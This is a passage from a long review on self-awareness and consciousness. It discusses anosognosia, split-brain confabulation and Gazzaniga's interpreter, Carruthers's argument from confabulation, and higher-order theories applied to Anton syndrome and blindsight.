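The critique casts most doubt on Kletenik's map for paralysis, which includes the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that also appear in maps for unrelated conditions. Studies that looked directly at where patients had damage provide better evidence for the insula. The hippocampus and precuneus are not on the critics' list of the most frequent regions, but the shared memory network is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has checked the result with another method.

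### Motivated denial and neglect

Gainotti (2026) recounts in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that Babinski wondered whether his patients lacked knowledge of their paralysis or denied it to protect themselves. Weinstein and Kahn later argued for protective denial. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they interviewed patients' relatives and close associates and found that, before their illness, those with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. Clinicians have also seen some patients become depressed as their awareness returns, which one would expect if unawareness had been sparing them distress.

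Neither observation is strong evidence. Relatives who have just watched someone deny that their arm is paralysed may more easily remember earlier denials, and anyone might become depressed on discovering that they are paralysed. Motivation also does not explain why so many hemianopia patients accept their blindness as soon as a test reveals it, or why the man who had lost his colour vision was astonished.

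Some patients know about one deficit but not another, which is a further problem for this explanation. In spatial neglect, people fail to notice or respond to things on one side, usually the left. Jehkonen and colleagues studied 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew that one side of their body was weak but not that they had neglect, and only two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. If people denied what upset them most, one would expect more of them to deny the weakness.

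Emotion may still affect whether patients take in evidence about their condition. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative feelings in patients who were unaware of their paralysis. Awareness improved after the negative feelings but not after the positive ones. A simple theory of denial as self-protection would suggest the opposite, since distress should give people more reason to deny their condition.

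Neglect is a more serious rival explanation for unawareness of paralysis, because a person who ignores the left side of their body might never find out that it does not move. When asked to cross out lines on a page, patients in Pacella's unaware group found an average of 19, against 28 for the aware group. One of the three systems the researchers identified also directs attention.

But neglect often occurs without unawareness of paralysis, as in Jehkonen's ten patients. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* also describes a study by Ronchi and colleagues of 29 people with right-hemisphere damage. All 17 who had neglect were unaware of some aspect of it, yet the patients as a group knew about their motor problems. Even after Pacella's team adjusted for neglect, the damaged tracts helped predict who was unaware. Neglect probably makes paralysis harder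 to discover for some patients, and other damage then stops them from accepting it.

Neglect explains less about why patients are unaware of visual deficits. A patient with hemianopia who keeps turning towards the blind side is not ignoring it, and neglect of one side cannot explain why someone fails to notice a blind area in the centre of their view or that everything has turned grey.

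## Split-brain patients: explaining actions without knowing their cause

People with anosognosia are wrong about what they can do, whereas split-brain patients can know what they have just done and still give a false account of why they did it.

Split-brain patients have had a callosotomy, an operation that cuts the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the cerebral hemispheres. The corpus callosum is the main connection between the hemispheres and contains about 250 million nerve fibres (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Surgeons now perform the operation rarely, as a last resort. In some earlier patients they also cut smaller tracts that link the hemispheres, which is one reason patients' results differ.

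In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note that split-brain patients behave normally around other people and say they feel unchanged. After an initial recovery period, the effects of the surgery appear mostly in experiments that control which hemisphere receives each stimulus.

### How experimenters reach one hemisphere

As the blindsight cases showed, each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. To show a picture to only one hemisphere, the experimenter flashes it to one side of a dot while the patient stares at the dot, a method called lateralised presentation. Covering one eye would not work, because each eye sees both halves of the field. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used flashes of 100 to 150 milliseconds, which are too brief for the patient to look towards the picture. Lateralised presentation also works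 for touch, because signals from each hand go mainly to the opposite hemisphere.

In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. A patient who closes their eyes and holds a comb in the right hand can therefore say what it is. With the comb in the left hand, the patient can't name it but will run it through their hair if asked to use it. The right hemisphere receives information about the comb and controls the left hand, but the surgery has cut its main connection to the areas that produce words.

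Patients can sometimes get around this barrier. The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* describes a patient who cannot name a key that appears on his left. If he first points to a picture of a key with his left hand, he can then say "key", presumably because he sees where his hand is pointing. In some patients, the right hemisphere may also acquire some speech years after the operation, so Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, recommend checking for it periodically.

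### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

The best-known false explanation came from P.S., a right-handed boy whose surgeon cut his corpus callosum completely in January 1976. Gazzaniga and LeDoux (1978) described the trial in which he gave it, and Gazzaniga has often retold the story.

1. Two pictures appeared at the same time. A chicken claw on the right went to the left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left went to the right hemisphere.
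2. P.S. looked at a row of other pictures and pointed with each hand to the one that went best with what he had seen.
3. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
4. The experimenters asked him why he had pointed to those two.
5. He said that the claw goes with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

Both choices were sensible, and P.S. was right about the chicken. The snow scene almost certainly explains the shovel, but he did not mention it. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* reports that both hemispheres could see the whole row of answer cards, which makes his answer easier to understand. He could talk about the claw, the chicken and the shovel under his left hand, and a chicken shed connects all three.

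Descriptions of the trial often say that the left hemisphere "saw" the claw and "made up" the story. Taken literally, this treats each hemisphere as a person, which is the main point in dispute about these patients. It is safer to say that the left hemisphere received the image of the claw and that P.S. told the story.

In a second example, experimenters present a command to walk only to the right hemisphere, and the patient gets up and starts walking. According to Macmillan Learning (2024), when asked why, the patient says something like "I'm going into the house to get a Coke" instead of admitting to not knowing.

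### The interpreter

Gazzaniga explains these answers by proposing that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that continually generates explanations of what the person does and feels from whatever information reaches it. When that information doesn't include the real cause, the interpreter produces the most plausible explanation available, and the person believes it.

He also thinks the interpreter operates in everyone. In MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), he recalls realising after P.S.'s answer that "we do that all day long". Healthy brains contain many separate systems that produce impulses and emotions, and in his view people constantly explain these to themselves without knowing where they came from.

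The hypothesis about split-brain patients is much better supported than the one about everyone else. With a split-brain patient, the experimenter knows the cause of the action, having supplied it, and knows that surgery has largely cut that cause off from speech. Nobody has a comparable record of what causes actions in ordinary life, though Nisbett and Wilson's experiment on product choices comes closest to providing one.

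Even for P.S., the evidence has a weakness. Gazzaniga says he asked the question "sort of confrontationally", and asking "Why did you do that?" implies that the person had a reason. Someone who has no idea why they acted may feel obliged to suggest one. P.S.'s remark about shovels and sheds is also true in itself, and only the context makes it a claim about why he chose the shovel. It would help to know how sure he was, and whether he would have said "I don't know" if offered that option.

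Bekir and colleagues describe a more recent patient, TJ, who also seemed to explain away a failure. They asked her to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. With her right hand she could not make a two-by-two square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she then got five of six patterns right. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have been involved, but they tried only two patterns with her right hand and call the observation anecdotal. Bad eyesight is also a reasonable guess for anyone who suddenly cannot copy a simple pattern.

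### The case for two subjects

LeDoux and colleagues thought that P.S.'s right hemisphere had its own conscious subject. If so, the subject that explained the shovel was not the one that chose it. The right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it understood language unusually well, and P.S. could arrange Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, to answer questions put to it.

The experimenter would say "Who blank?" aloud and flash the words "are you?" on the left. P.S. spelled "Paul", his name. When the experimenter asked in the same way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words aloud.

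They also asked him to rate 16 words from good to bad, presenting each word to one hemisphere and then the other. His ratings were consistently more negative when the word went to the right hemisphere. In a similar test about a month later, the two ratings were identical for 12 of 16 words and differed by more than one point only for "dope".

LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had a sense of self and its own way of valuing things. They warned that P.S. was unusual and that his case shows what can exist rather than what normally does. Their results have a simpler explanation, since a boy may name one job at one time and another later, or rate a word differently when his mood changes. The differences between the hemispheres would be more convincing if the researchers had asked each one the same question several times and received consistent answers.

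A more general argument for two subjects relies on patients' failure to integrate information from the two sides. Most split-brain patients cannot say whether two pictures match if one appears on the left and the other on the right. The Brains Blog compares this with sending messages and getting replies that each show an understanding of only the latest one. The sender might reasonably suspect that different people were answering. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that some human beings have more than one conscious mind.

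### Responses across the whole visual field

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, challenged this picture by testing two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Like earlier patients, they could not compare stimuli across the midline. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and did well above chance at saying where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud.

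According to the standard account, split-brain patients should be able to respond to things on the left only with the left hand. Pinto and colleagues also asked the patients how confident they were, taking high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. How the patients responded made no difference on the high-confidence trials either.

De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was much better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. It did not matter which hand he used or whether he spoke. His perception seemed to be divided, but not his control of his body.

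Pinto and colleagues infer that the patient is still one person, who perceives the whole visual field but cannot combine its two halves. De Haan and colleagues liken this to watching a film in which the sound and picture are out of sync. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, call this a challenge to the classical view.

### Cross-cueing and other routes

*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) gives three other explanations for the same results. It develops an objection that Volz and Gazzaniga made in 2017.

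In cross-cueing, one hemisphere produces a small movement or other signal that the other can detect. If something appears on the left, for example, a slight movement of the eyes or face might be enough for the left hemisphere to work out where it was. These patients had had many years to learn to use such signals. Conveying what an object is would be harder, unless the patient had only a few possibilities to choose from.

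The patient L.B. shows how well such cueing can work. Experimenters flashed the numbers 2 to 9 on his left, one at a time, and he named them accurately, but he took steadily longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". If each step took 150 milliseconds (an invented figure), he would need 900 milliseconds longer to say "eight" than "two". Someone who could simply read the numbers would take about the same time for both. Reaction times can therefore reveal cueing even when every answer is correct.

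The second explanation is that either hemisphere can control either arm in simple tasks such as pointing. The right hemisphere could then point with the right hand to something on the left without passing information to the left hemisphere. Another patient, J.W., once seemed to combine words across the hemispheres when he drew a bow and arrow after seeing "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other. When the words were "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Volz and colleagues think the hemispheres took turns controlling the hand.

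The third explanation is that information crosses through connections deep in the brain, which callosotomy leaves intact.

Pinto and colleagues had replied that cueing ought to take time, yet their patient pointed just as quickly when the hand and the stimulus were on opposite sides. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could make cueing fast, and that pointing with either hand might not need it. They conceded that control of the arms cannot explain correct spoken answers about things on the left. But Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for those experiments, so nobody can check whether the patients cued themselves.

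This is a serious gap, because the two views disagree most about spoken responses. But the cross-cueing account is difficult to test if cues can be invisible and as fast as ordinary vision, because it is hard to see what behaviour could rule them out. Volz and colleagues suggest recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout the experiment, which would at least make visible cues easier to detect.

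### What separate processing does not settle

Volz and colleagues also cite experiments in which split-brain patients benefited from using both hemispheres. Holtzman and Gazzaniga (1985) found that these patients could remember two sequences of patterns, one on each side, while healthy people could not remember both. Luck and colleagues (1994) found that patients located a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both halves of the visual field as when they were all on one side. Healthy people were no faster. Volz and colleagues conclude that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness.

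The experiments are good evidence that the hemispheres process things separately, but they do not show that there are two conscious subjects, since healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel. De Haan and colleagues add that when healthy people track moving objects on both sides at once, each hemisphere handles one side, yet the people seem to experience a single scene.

The review by de Haan and colleagues is especially useful because Pinto and Volz both contributed to it. They agree that all patients tested so far can report that something has appeared, and where, across the whole visual field. They also suggest that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name what appeared there. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

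They propose a test in which the patient freely picks one of four options and indicates the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent subjects choosing at random would agree on about a quarter of trials, and the chance of their agreeing ten times in a row would be about one in a million. Consistent disagreement would be strong evidence for two subjects, but consistent agreement would be harder to interpret, because the hemispheres share a life history and may favour the same options, as P.S.'s later ratings suggest. Information about the choice might also pass between the hemispheres by one of the routes Volz and colleagues describe.

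### One centimetre of corpus callosum

In one new patient, BT, the surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in the splenium. Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned BT and other patients for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Activity in the two hemispheres was still coordinated in patients who had kept some of these fibres, but not in those whose corpus callosum had been cut completely.

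Bekir and colleagues compared BT with three patients whose surgeons had cut the entire corpus callosum. In one test, the experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient had to point to the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. In another, blindfolded patients named everyday objects by touch.

| | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum | About 1 cm left | Fully cut | Fully cut | Fully cut |
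| Months since surgery | 70 or more | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| Touch located on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touch located on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Objects named, right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Objects named, left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers had expected BT to integrate only visual information, but he did well on every task. The other three failed tasks that required information to cross between the hemispheres. TJ's results are the clearest. She located every touch when she used the hand that had been touched, but did worse than chance when she had to use the other. NR's results are less clear because he named three of five objects in his left hand, and four would have counted as better than chance.

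Bekir and colleagues take these results as support for the classical account and against Pinto's. But they did not ask patients to point to a light with either hand or to say whether one had appeared, two of the tasks on which Pinto's patients did best. The new patients also had much less time to learn to compensate. Testing them again in ten years would help show whether Pinto's findings depend on learning.

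According to Fernandez, Michael Miller, who led the scanning study, said that a connection at the back of the brain may be all that unified consciousness needs. BT's results do show that a small connection can support normal behaviour. But concluding from them that he has one consciousness requires assuming that a loss of integration splits consciousness in two, and Pinto and colleagues reject that assumption.

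### Who is unaware of what

Inner-awareness theories can accept either answer to the unity question, but the answer affects what P.S. was unaware of.

If there were two subjects, one saw the claw and the other saw the snow scene, and each could have been fully aware of their own experience. The one who spoke had no experience of snow to be unaware of. Their explanation of the shovel was a guess about why someone else had chosen it, stated as if they had chosen it themselves.

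If there was one subject, P.S. saw both pictures but did not mention the snow when he explained his choice. He may have been aware of seeing snow but unable to put it into words, as de Haan and colleagues suggest for patients who say they saw nothing. He may have noticed the scene but not connected it with the shovel. His right hemisphere may have processed the scene unconsciously, in which case he had no experience of it to be aware of. Or he may have had an experience of snow without being aware of it, which would refute the universal claim. The trial gives no reason to prefer this last possibility.

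On all of these readings, P.S. was wrong about the cause of his action. He did not misdescribe the claw or say that he had seen something he had not, unlike a patient with Anton syndrome who describes an object that is not there.

TJ is a harder case. When researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing in it, yet she could accurately locate touches on that hand with its thumb. Her statement was about whether she was having an experience, not why she had done something. It was true if there were two subjects, or if her right hemisphere processed the touch unconsciously. If there was one subject who did feel the object, it was false, and her case resembles that of a blindsight patient who denies a dim experience. So we would have to settle the dispute about unity before concluding that split-brain patients' false statements concern only the causes of their actions.

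Some positions fall between one subject and two. Two subjects might share some experiences but not others, or a single mind might divide only during an experiment. Schechter rejects the idea of temporary division because the physical disconnection is the same inside and outside the laboratory. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the idea may be less odd than it sounds, since a mind could be a pattern of brain activity, and patterns can change quickly. If so, the number of subjects who can speak with authority about what P.S. feels might depend on how the experimenter presents the question.

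### Carruthers's argument from confabulation

The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses cases like these to argue that people never have direct knowledge of their own judgements, intentions and decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he holds that people work out their own thoughts with the same ability they use to work out other people's. They have more evidence in their own case, including what they see, feel, imagine and say in inner speech, but they still have to interpret it.

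The argument from confabulation goes roughly as follows.

1. Split-brain patients sometimes attribute reasons or intentions to themselves that did not cause their actions. They do this by interpreting their behaviour and circumstances.
2. They do not notice that they are interpreting. It seems to them that they simply know.
3. So the impression of simply knowing one's own mind is not good evidence that one has direct access to it.
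4. People need an ability to interpret minds anyway, in order to understand others.
5. That ability can explain both the cases in which people are right about themselves and the cases in which they are wrong.
6. So there is no good reason to suppose that people also have direct access to their own judgements, intentions and decisions.

The patient who says he is going to get a Coke helps Carruthers's argument because the patient seems to be reporting a present intention. P.S. was explaining a past action, and a person could have direct access to their intentions but still be wrong about what caused their past actions. The Coke example is ambiguous, however, because the patient may have just thought of getting a Coke and really intend to get one by the time he answers. His statement about his intention would then be true, and only the suggestion that this was why he stood up would be false.

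The most common reply is that occasional confabulation does not show that all self-knowledge is interpretation. People sometimes fill gaps in their memories with plausible inventions, and nobody concludes that they never remember anything. If people have both direct access to their own mental states and an ability to interpret themselves, interpretation should take over when direct access fails. Split-brain surgery is likely to cause such a failure because it cuts the main route between the cause of the left hand's action and the areas that produce speech. On this view, P.S. should confabulate.

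Carruthers can respond that people with intact brains confabulate too. He can also ask why, if there are two ways of knowing one's own mind, people can't tell which one they are using. Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols replied in 2009 that perhaps they can, because people who confabulate often express little confidence in their answers. If that is generally true, premise 2 is doubtful. This is another reason to wish the accounts of P.S. included a measure of how sure he was.

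P.S.'s answer fits both views. He explained the chicken correctly and the shovel incorrectly, with no apparent change in manner. Carruthers would say that P.S. interpreted his own behaviour both times and happened to have the right evidence about the chicken. Carruthers's opponents would say that P.S. knew directly why he had chosen the chicken and had to guess about the shovel. Carruthers's argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that one ability is a simpler explanation than two. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer his view, since brains often have more than one way of doing something.

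Even if the argument succeeds, it has limited bearing on inner-awareness theories. It concerns knowledge of thoughts, decisions and reasons, and Carruthers allows that people can recognise their own perceptions and bodily sensations without this kind of interpretation.

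## What each theory must say when report and experience disagree

Carruthers exempts perceptions and bodily sensations from his argument, and those are the states in dispute when GY denies seeing and H.S. claims to see. Inner-awareness theorists therefore need their own account of such patients. The three theories explain them differently, and Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory makes the boldest prediction.

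### Thoughts that are enough for experience

Rosenthal holds that a thought about a mental state makes the state conscious only under certain conditions, which Lane and Liang (2008) list in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*. The person must actually be having the thought, not merely be disposed to have it. The thought must assert that they are in the state, so wondering or hoping does not count. It must also not seem to them to rest on an inference. If a therapist persuades someone that they are angry, their thought about the anger seems to them like a conclusion from evidence, so the anger may remain unconscious.

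A thought that meets these conditions determines what the experience is like. Rosenthal holds that if someone's visual system represents red but they have a suitable thought that they are seeing blue, their experience will be like seeing blue. He also holds that someone with a suitable thought that they are seeing scissors will have an experience like seeing scissors, even if they have no first-order visual state at all.

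If H.S. had such a thought, she had a visual experience, and Macpherson is wrong to think she had none. H.S. would have been right about her experience and wrong only about her eyesight. The thought would be enough for the experience, without Goldenberg's mental images.

The prediction does not cover every patient with Anton syndrome. H.S. admitted that she had "guessed a little" about the scissors, and a thought that seems to the thinker to be a guess may not be the kind of thought the theory requires. The man who would not try to count the doctor's fingers may not have thought he was seeing a hand. Macpherson thinks such patients are in a state they cannot tell apart from a judgement, but if that state is not a thought, Rosenthal's theory does not apply to it. The prediction is clear but very difficult to test, because nobody can independently check whether a patient's words express a suitable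 thought.

### Empty higher-order thoughts

*Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2022) credits Neander with distinguishing mild misrepresentation, in which a higher-order thought misdescribes an existing first-order state, from radical misrepresentation, in which no such state exists. Rosenthal regards the line between them as arbitrary. If a man thinks he is in pain when he feels only pressure, one can describe his thought as a mistake about the pressure or as a thought about a pain that does not exist. Rosenthal thinks the man's experience is the same under either description.

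Critics see a dilemma for higher-order theories when a first-order state and the higher-order thought about it disagree. The thought seems irrelevant to consciousness if experience follows the first-order state, and the first-order state seems irrelevant if experience follows the thought. Rosenthal accepts that experience follows the thought and uses first-order states to explain most of what people can do with what they perceive, such as telling an X from an O.

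Block further objects that the theory seems to violate its own starting principle when the higher-order thought is empty. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) starts from the commonsense idea that conscious states differ from others because we are aware of ourselves as being in them. But when the thought is empty, there is no such state for the person to be in. A state that does not exist can hardly be conscious, so only the thought itself could be, and the person is usually not aware of having that thought.

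*The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, by Lau and Brown, describes Rosenthal's reply that the non-existent state is the conscious one, meaning only that the higher-order thought describes the person as being in it. Similarly, if I wrongly believe that you wrote a letter complaining about a university policy, the letter I have in mind is about the policy, although you never wrote it. Lau and Brown report that some of their readers find this reply perfectly sensible and others find it unacceptable.

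The analogy shows that we can describe things that do not exist, but not that they can do anything. If the university is annoyed about a letter that no one wrote, the cause is a false belief that someone wrote it. If the patient really has an experience, it is more natural to look for it in the thought, which does exist.

Brown takes this option. He holds that having an experience consists in having the right higher-order state, and that first-order states are never phenomenally conscious, even in ordinary seeing. This answers Block, and it combines experience and inner awareness (links 3 and 4) in one state, as self-representationalism does. But it changes the universal claim. Having an experience would still involve being aware of oneself as being in a first-order state, but the experience would be the higher-order state, which the person is usually unaware of.

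### Evidence from missing or weak vision

Lau and Brown try to turn Block's objection against first-order theories. If real people have experiences for which their first-order states are missing or too weak, those cases are a problem for anyone who thinks experience requires only first-order states.

Lau and Brown's most dramatic example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome in which patients hallucinate vividly after damage that includes the primary visual cortex. On a popular theory associated with Victor Lamme, we consciously see motion only when signals pass from the primary visual cortex to a motion area and back. Patients without a working primary visual cortex cannot have this return signal, yet they describe faces and objects while hallucinating and are otherwise mentally sound. Lau and Brown see no more reason to doubt their reports than anyone else's. Patients with Anton syndrome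 are different, because their judgement about their own sight is known to be faulty.

However, Lau and Brown acknowledge that none of these patients had lost the whole visual cortex. Someone who thinks first-order states suffice for experience can say that the relevant states are in the surviving areas, some of which represent faces and objects. Lau and Brown find this location more plausible than the primary visual cortex. The cases therefore count against Lamme's account much more than against first-order theories in general. Kirkeby-Hinrup defends misrepresentation, but he argued in 2014 that these cases are not evidence of it.

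Rahnev and colleagues (2011) provide a less dramatic example. They showed healthy people striped patterns in attended and unattended places, making the unattended patterns stronger so that sensitivity (d′) was equal in both. People still said they saw a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. When judging which way the stripes tilted, they also rated the unattended patterns as more visible, although their answers were no more accurate.

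Rahnev's explanation uses signal detection theory, as the explanation of GY did. Attention makes the visual signal less variable, but people seem to use the same criterion for attended and unattended places. The following figures are invented.

| | Attended | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Average signal with no pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Average signal with a pattern | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
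| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Says "yes" to a pattern, criterion 1.5 | 31% | 60% |
| Says "yes" to a blank, criterion 1.5 | 7% | 23% |

The noisier signal crosses the criterion more often, though it is no more informative. Lau and Brown count the criterion as higher-order because a person can set it only by using information about their own visual signals, such as how strong those signals are when no stimulus is present.

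The dispute between Phillips and his critics about what a criterion is arises here too. Rahnev's subjects may have had more vivid experiences in the unattended places, or may only have been readier to say yes. The visibility ratings favour the first explanation, as does the persistence of the effect when subjects got feedback after each trial. But a higher-order theorist could also explain GY by saying that his higher-order states underestimate his vision, while those of Rahnev's subjects overestimate theirs. A theory that allows errors in both directions needs an independent way of predicting which will occur.

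Lau and Brown also mention peripheral vision, which seems to them more colourful and detailed than the retina can explain. They admit this is their least decisive example because it relies on introspection.

They leave open whether patients with missing first-order states have normal experiences. They also consider a view on which first-order and higher-order states jointly determine the experience, as force and mass determine an object's acceleration. On this view, the higher-order state represents the person as vividly seeing whatever a particular first-order state represents, and that first-order state supplies the details. If the first-order state is missing, the person has a sense of seeing something, but nothing in particular.

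In Anton syndrome, this view fits the man who said he could see "well" but reported no fingers. It fits H.S. less well, since she described a tanned face and small letters, although she may have guessed these details. Lau and Brown also concede that, while Rosenthal can say a pain hurts because the person represents themselves as being in pain, it is unclear why merely referring to a first-order state should make it feel like anything.

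### Radical confabulation

Lane and Liang use Anton syndrome against Rosenthal. They look for cases in which there is good reason to think both that no first-order state exists and that the person has an experience. Their main example is a patient whom Swartz and Brust described in 1984. He was blind and denied it. During delirium tremens, a severe form of alcohol withdrawal, he hallucinated, believed that his sight had returned and described his surroundings. A diagnosis of hallucination implies that the patient has experiences, so Lane and Liang think this case can't be explained by saying that he had none.

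Lane and Liang distinguish two versions of Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. In the version that scientists use, and that Rosenthal's own examples seem to support, an experience requires both a first-order state and a thought about it. A novice who learns the vocabulary of wine tasting, for example, becomes conscious of differences that their palate was already registering. The hallucinating patient is a counterexample to this version if he had no first-order state. In the version Rosenthal officially holds, the thought is enough, even if the first-order state doesn't exist. Lane and Liang object that this version doesn't specify when such empty thoughts should produce experiences. Rosenthal mentions wishful thinking and self-deception as causes, but most blind people know that they are blind, and wishing does not give them visual experiences, whereas alcohol withdrawal may. Lane and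 Liang conclude that using one version for ordinary cases and the other for awkward ones would be ad hoc and would make the theory unfalsifiable.

The complaint about prediction seems right. The claim that the patient had no first-order state is weaker, because a blind person's visual system can be active without signals from the eyes. Alcohol withdrawal makes sighted people hallucinate too, presumably without input from the eyes. Lane and Liang reply that, according to most clinical neurologists, the damage in Anton syndrome destroys the areas needed for imagery as well as sight. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that H.S. and other cortically blind patients could answer questions that seem to require visual imagery.

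They also suggest that Rosenthal could not count such activity as mental, since he defines sensory states by their role in perceiving. But as they themselves describe his view, he requires only that states of that kind once played that role. The patient could presumably see before, since he thought his sight had come back.

Two of Lane and Liang's other examples do not involve blindness. About half of congenitally deaf people with schizophrenia report hearing voices, though Lane and Liang acknowledge it is unclear what the patients mean by signs that interpreters translate as "heard". In Ramachandran's experiments, amputees with painfully clenched phantom hands put their remaining hand in a box with a mirror, so that the missing hand seemed to be back. Six out of ten felt the phantom move, and four could unclench it, which relieved their pain. None of the amputees believed the hand had really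 returned.

Lane and Liang think these people lack the beliefs needed for the right higher-order thoughts. But the theory doesn't seem to require those beliefs. An amputee can have the thought that they are feeling their hand open while knowing they have no hand, just as a person with Charles Bonnet syndrome can be aware of seeing a face while knowing nobody is there.

### Could a mismatch leave no experience?

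Some philosophers sympathetic to higher-order theories deny that an empty thought produces an experience. Kirkeby-Hinrup calls this the no-consciousness reply and attributes it to Gennaro and Wilberg. Gennaro thinks that a conscious state is made up of a thought and the state it is about, so nothing conscious occurs if the two do not match. On this view, but not on Rosenthal's, H.S. could think that she is seeing scissors and have no visual experience, as Macpherson supposes. The no-experience reading therefore does not refute all higher-order theories.

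Kirkeby-Hinrup argues against this reply from two premises that most people in the debate accept: the brain generates conscious states, and damage or faulty processing can corrupt brain states. He compares the transfer of information in the brain to a messenger on a flooded road carrying letters whose ink smudges on the way. Neurological faults often change what people experience without removing consciousness. So he thinks it would be odd if a fault in the processes that produce consciousness always resulted in no experience at all.

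The argument makes it plausible that higher-order thoughts are sometimes wrong. It gives less support to the claim that experience then follows the thought, because many of the strange experiences caused by brain damage may come from faulty first-order states. If damage to the visual system changes how things look, a first-order theorist can explain the change without supposing that a higher-order thought misrepresents a first-order state. However, Gennaro's view needs empirical support too, and Anton syndrome could provide it only if independent evidence showed that the patients have no visual experience.

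### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Higher-order theories are easier to test if researchers can find the brain areas that produce the higher-order states. Many suspect that the prefrontal cortex produces them. Kozuch (2013) argues in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness* that if such a theory were true, the states would probably be located there, and that damage there should cause deficits in consciousness. He concludes that the evidence from patients with prefrontal damage counts against the theories.

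Lau and Rosenthal have cited other lesion evidence for their view. Kozuch (2021) reviews it in *Underwhelming force* and concludes that it fails to support the claim that mental states are conscious when, and only when, other mental states represent them.

Kozuch's argument is a useful test because it does not depend on whether a particular patient's report is true. Its strength depends on how much prefrontal cortex a patient has lost and whether other areas can produce higher-order states. Lau and Brown allow that areas around the parietal lobe may also be involved, which makes higher-order theory harder to refute with prefrontal damage alone.

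Anton syndrome does little to help us choose between the theories. The few patients with prefrontal damage and a largely intact visual cortex claim more visual experience than one would expect. A higher-order theorist might suggest that the damage corrupts their thoughts about seeing rather than preventing them. But their visual cortex might also be producing images, so these cases do not favour any one theory.

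Scans of healthy people do not settle the matter either. Researchers have tried to work out what a person perceives from activity in their prefrontal cortex, and have treated success as support for higher-order theories and failure as evidence against them. Block doubts both inferences. The theories do not need the content of perception to be in prefrontal cortex, because a prefrontal state could point to a visual representation without repeating its content. If the content is there, it may belong to thoughts that follow perception.

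### Awareness that requires its experience

Self-representationalists and acquaintance theorists cannot say that H.S. was aware of a visual experience that did not exist. Rosenthal's theory implies that it could seem to someone that they are having an experience of a rose when they are not. Giustina notes that most theorists find this impossible or even inconceivable.

If the no-experience reading is correct, H.S. had no inner awareness of seeing, only a false judgement that she saw. Defenders of these theories have to separate two senses in which it might "seem" to her that she saw scissors. It may have been like seeing scissors for her, or she may only have been convinced that she saw them. Rosenthal thinks its being like seeing scissors for her consists only in her having the right kind of conviction. Acquaintance theorists think she could have that conviction without its being like seeing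 scissors for her. H.S. would give the same answers on both views, so her case illustrates the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

On the imagery reading, these theorists can agree that H.S. was aware of an image and judged it to be sight. The mistake lies entirely in her judgement unless inner awareness can also be wrong about an experience that exists. Kriegel gives the example of someone who seems, on reflection, to feel frustrated when they are really disappointed. He does not decide whether this is possible, since some philosophers hold that a feeling that seems like frustration is frustration. If it is possible, H.S.'s inner awareness might have presented an image as seeing before she made any judgement about it.

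The dispute over paralysis has the same structure. The theories disagree only about a patient who sincerely thinks they feel the arm move, although their intention to move it has produced no such feeling. Rosenthal's theory, unlike the other two, implies that the patient has the feeling anyway if the thought meets his conditions.

### Two readings of blindsight

If blindsight is unconscious vision, it fits the universal claim, since GY has neither an experience nor awareness of one. According to Lane and Liang, Weiskrantz invoked something like higher-order thoughts to explain blindsight, though he treated them only as a necessary condition for conscious vision.

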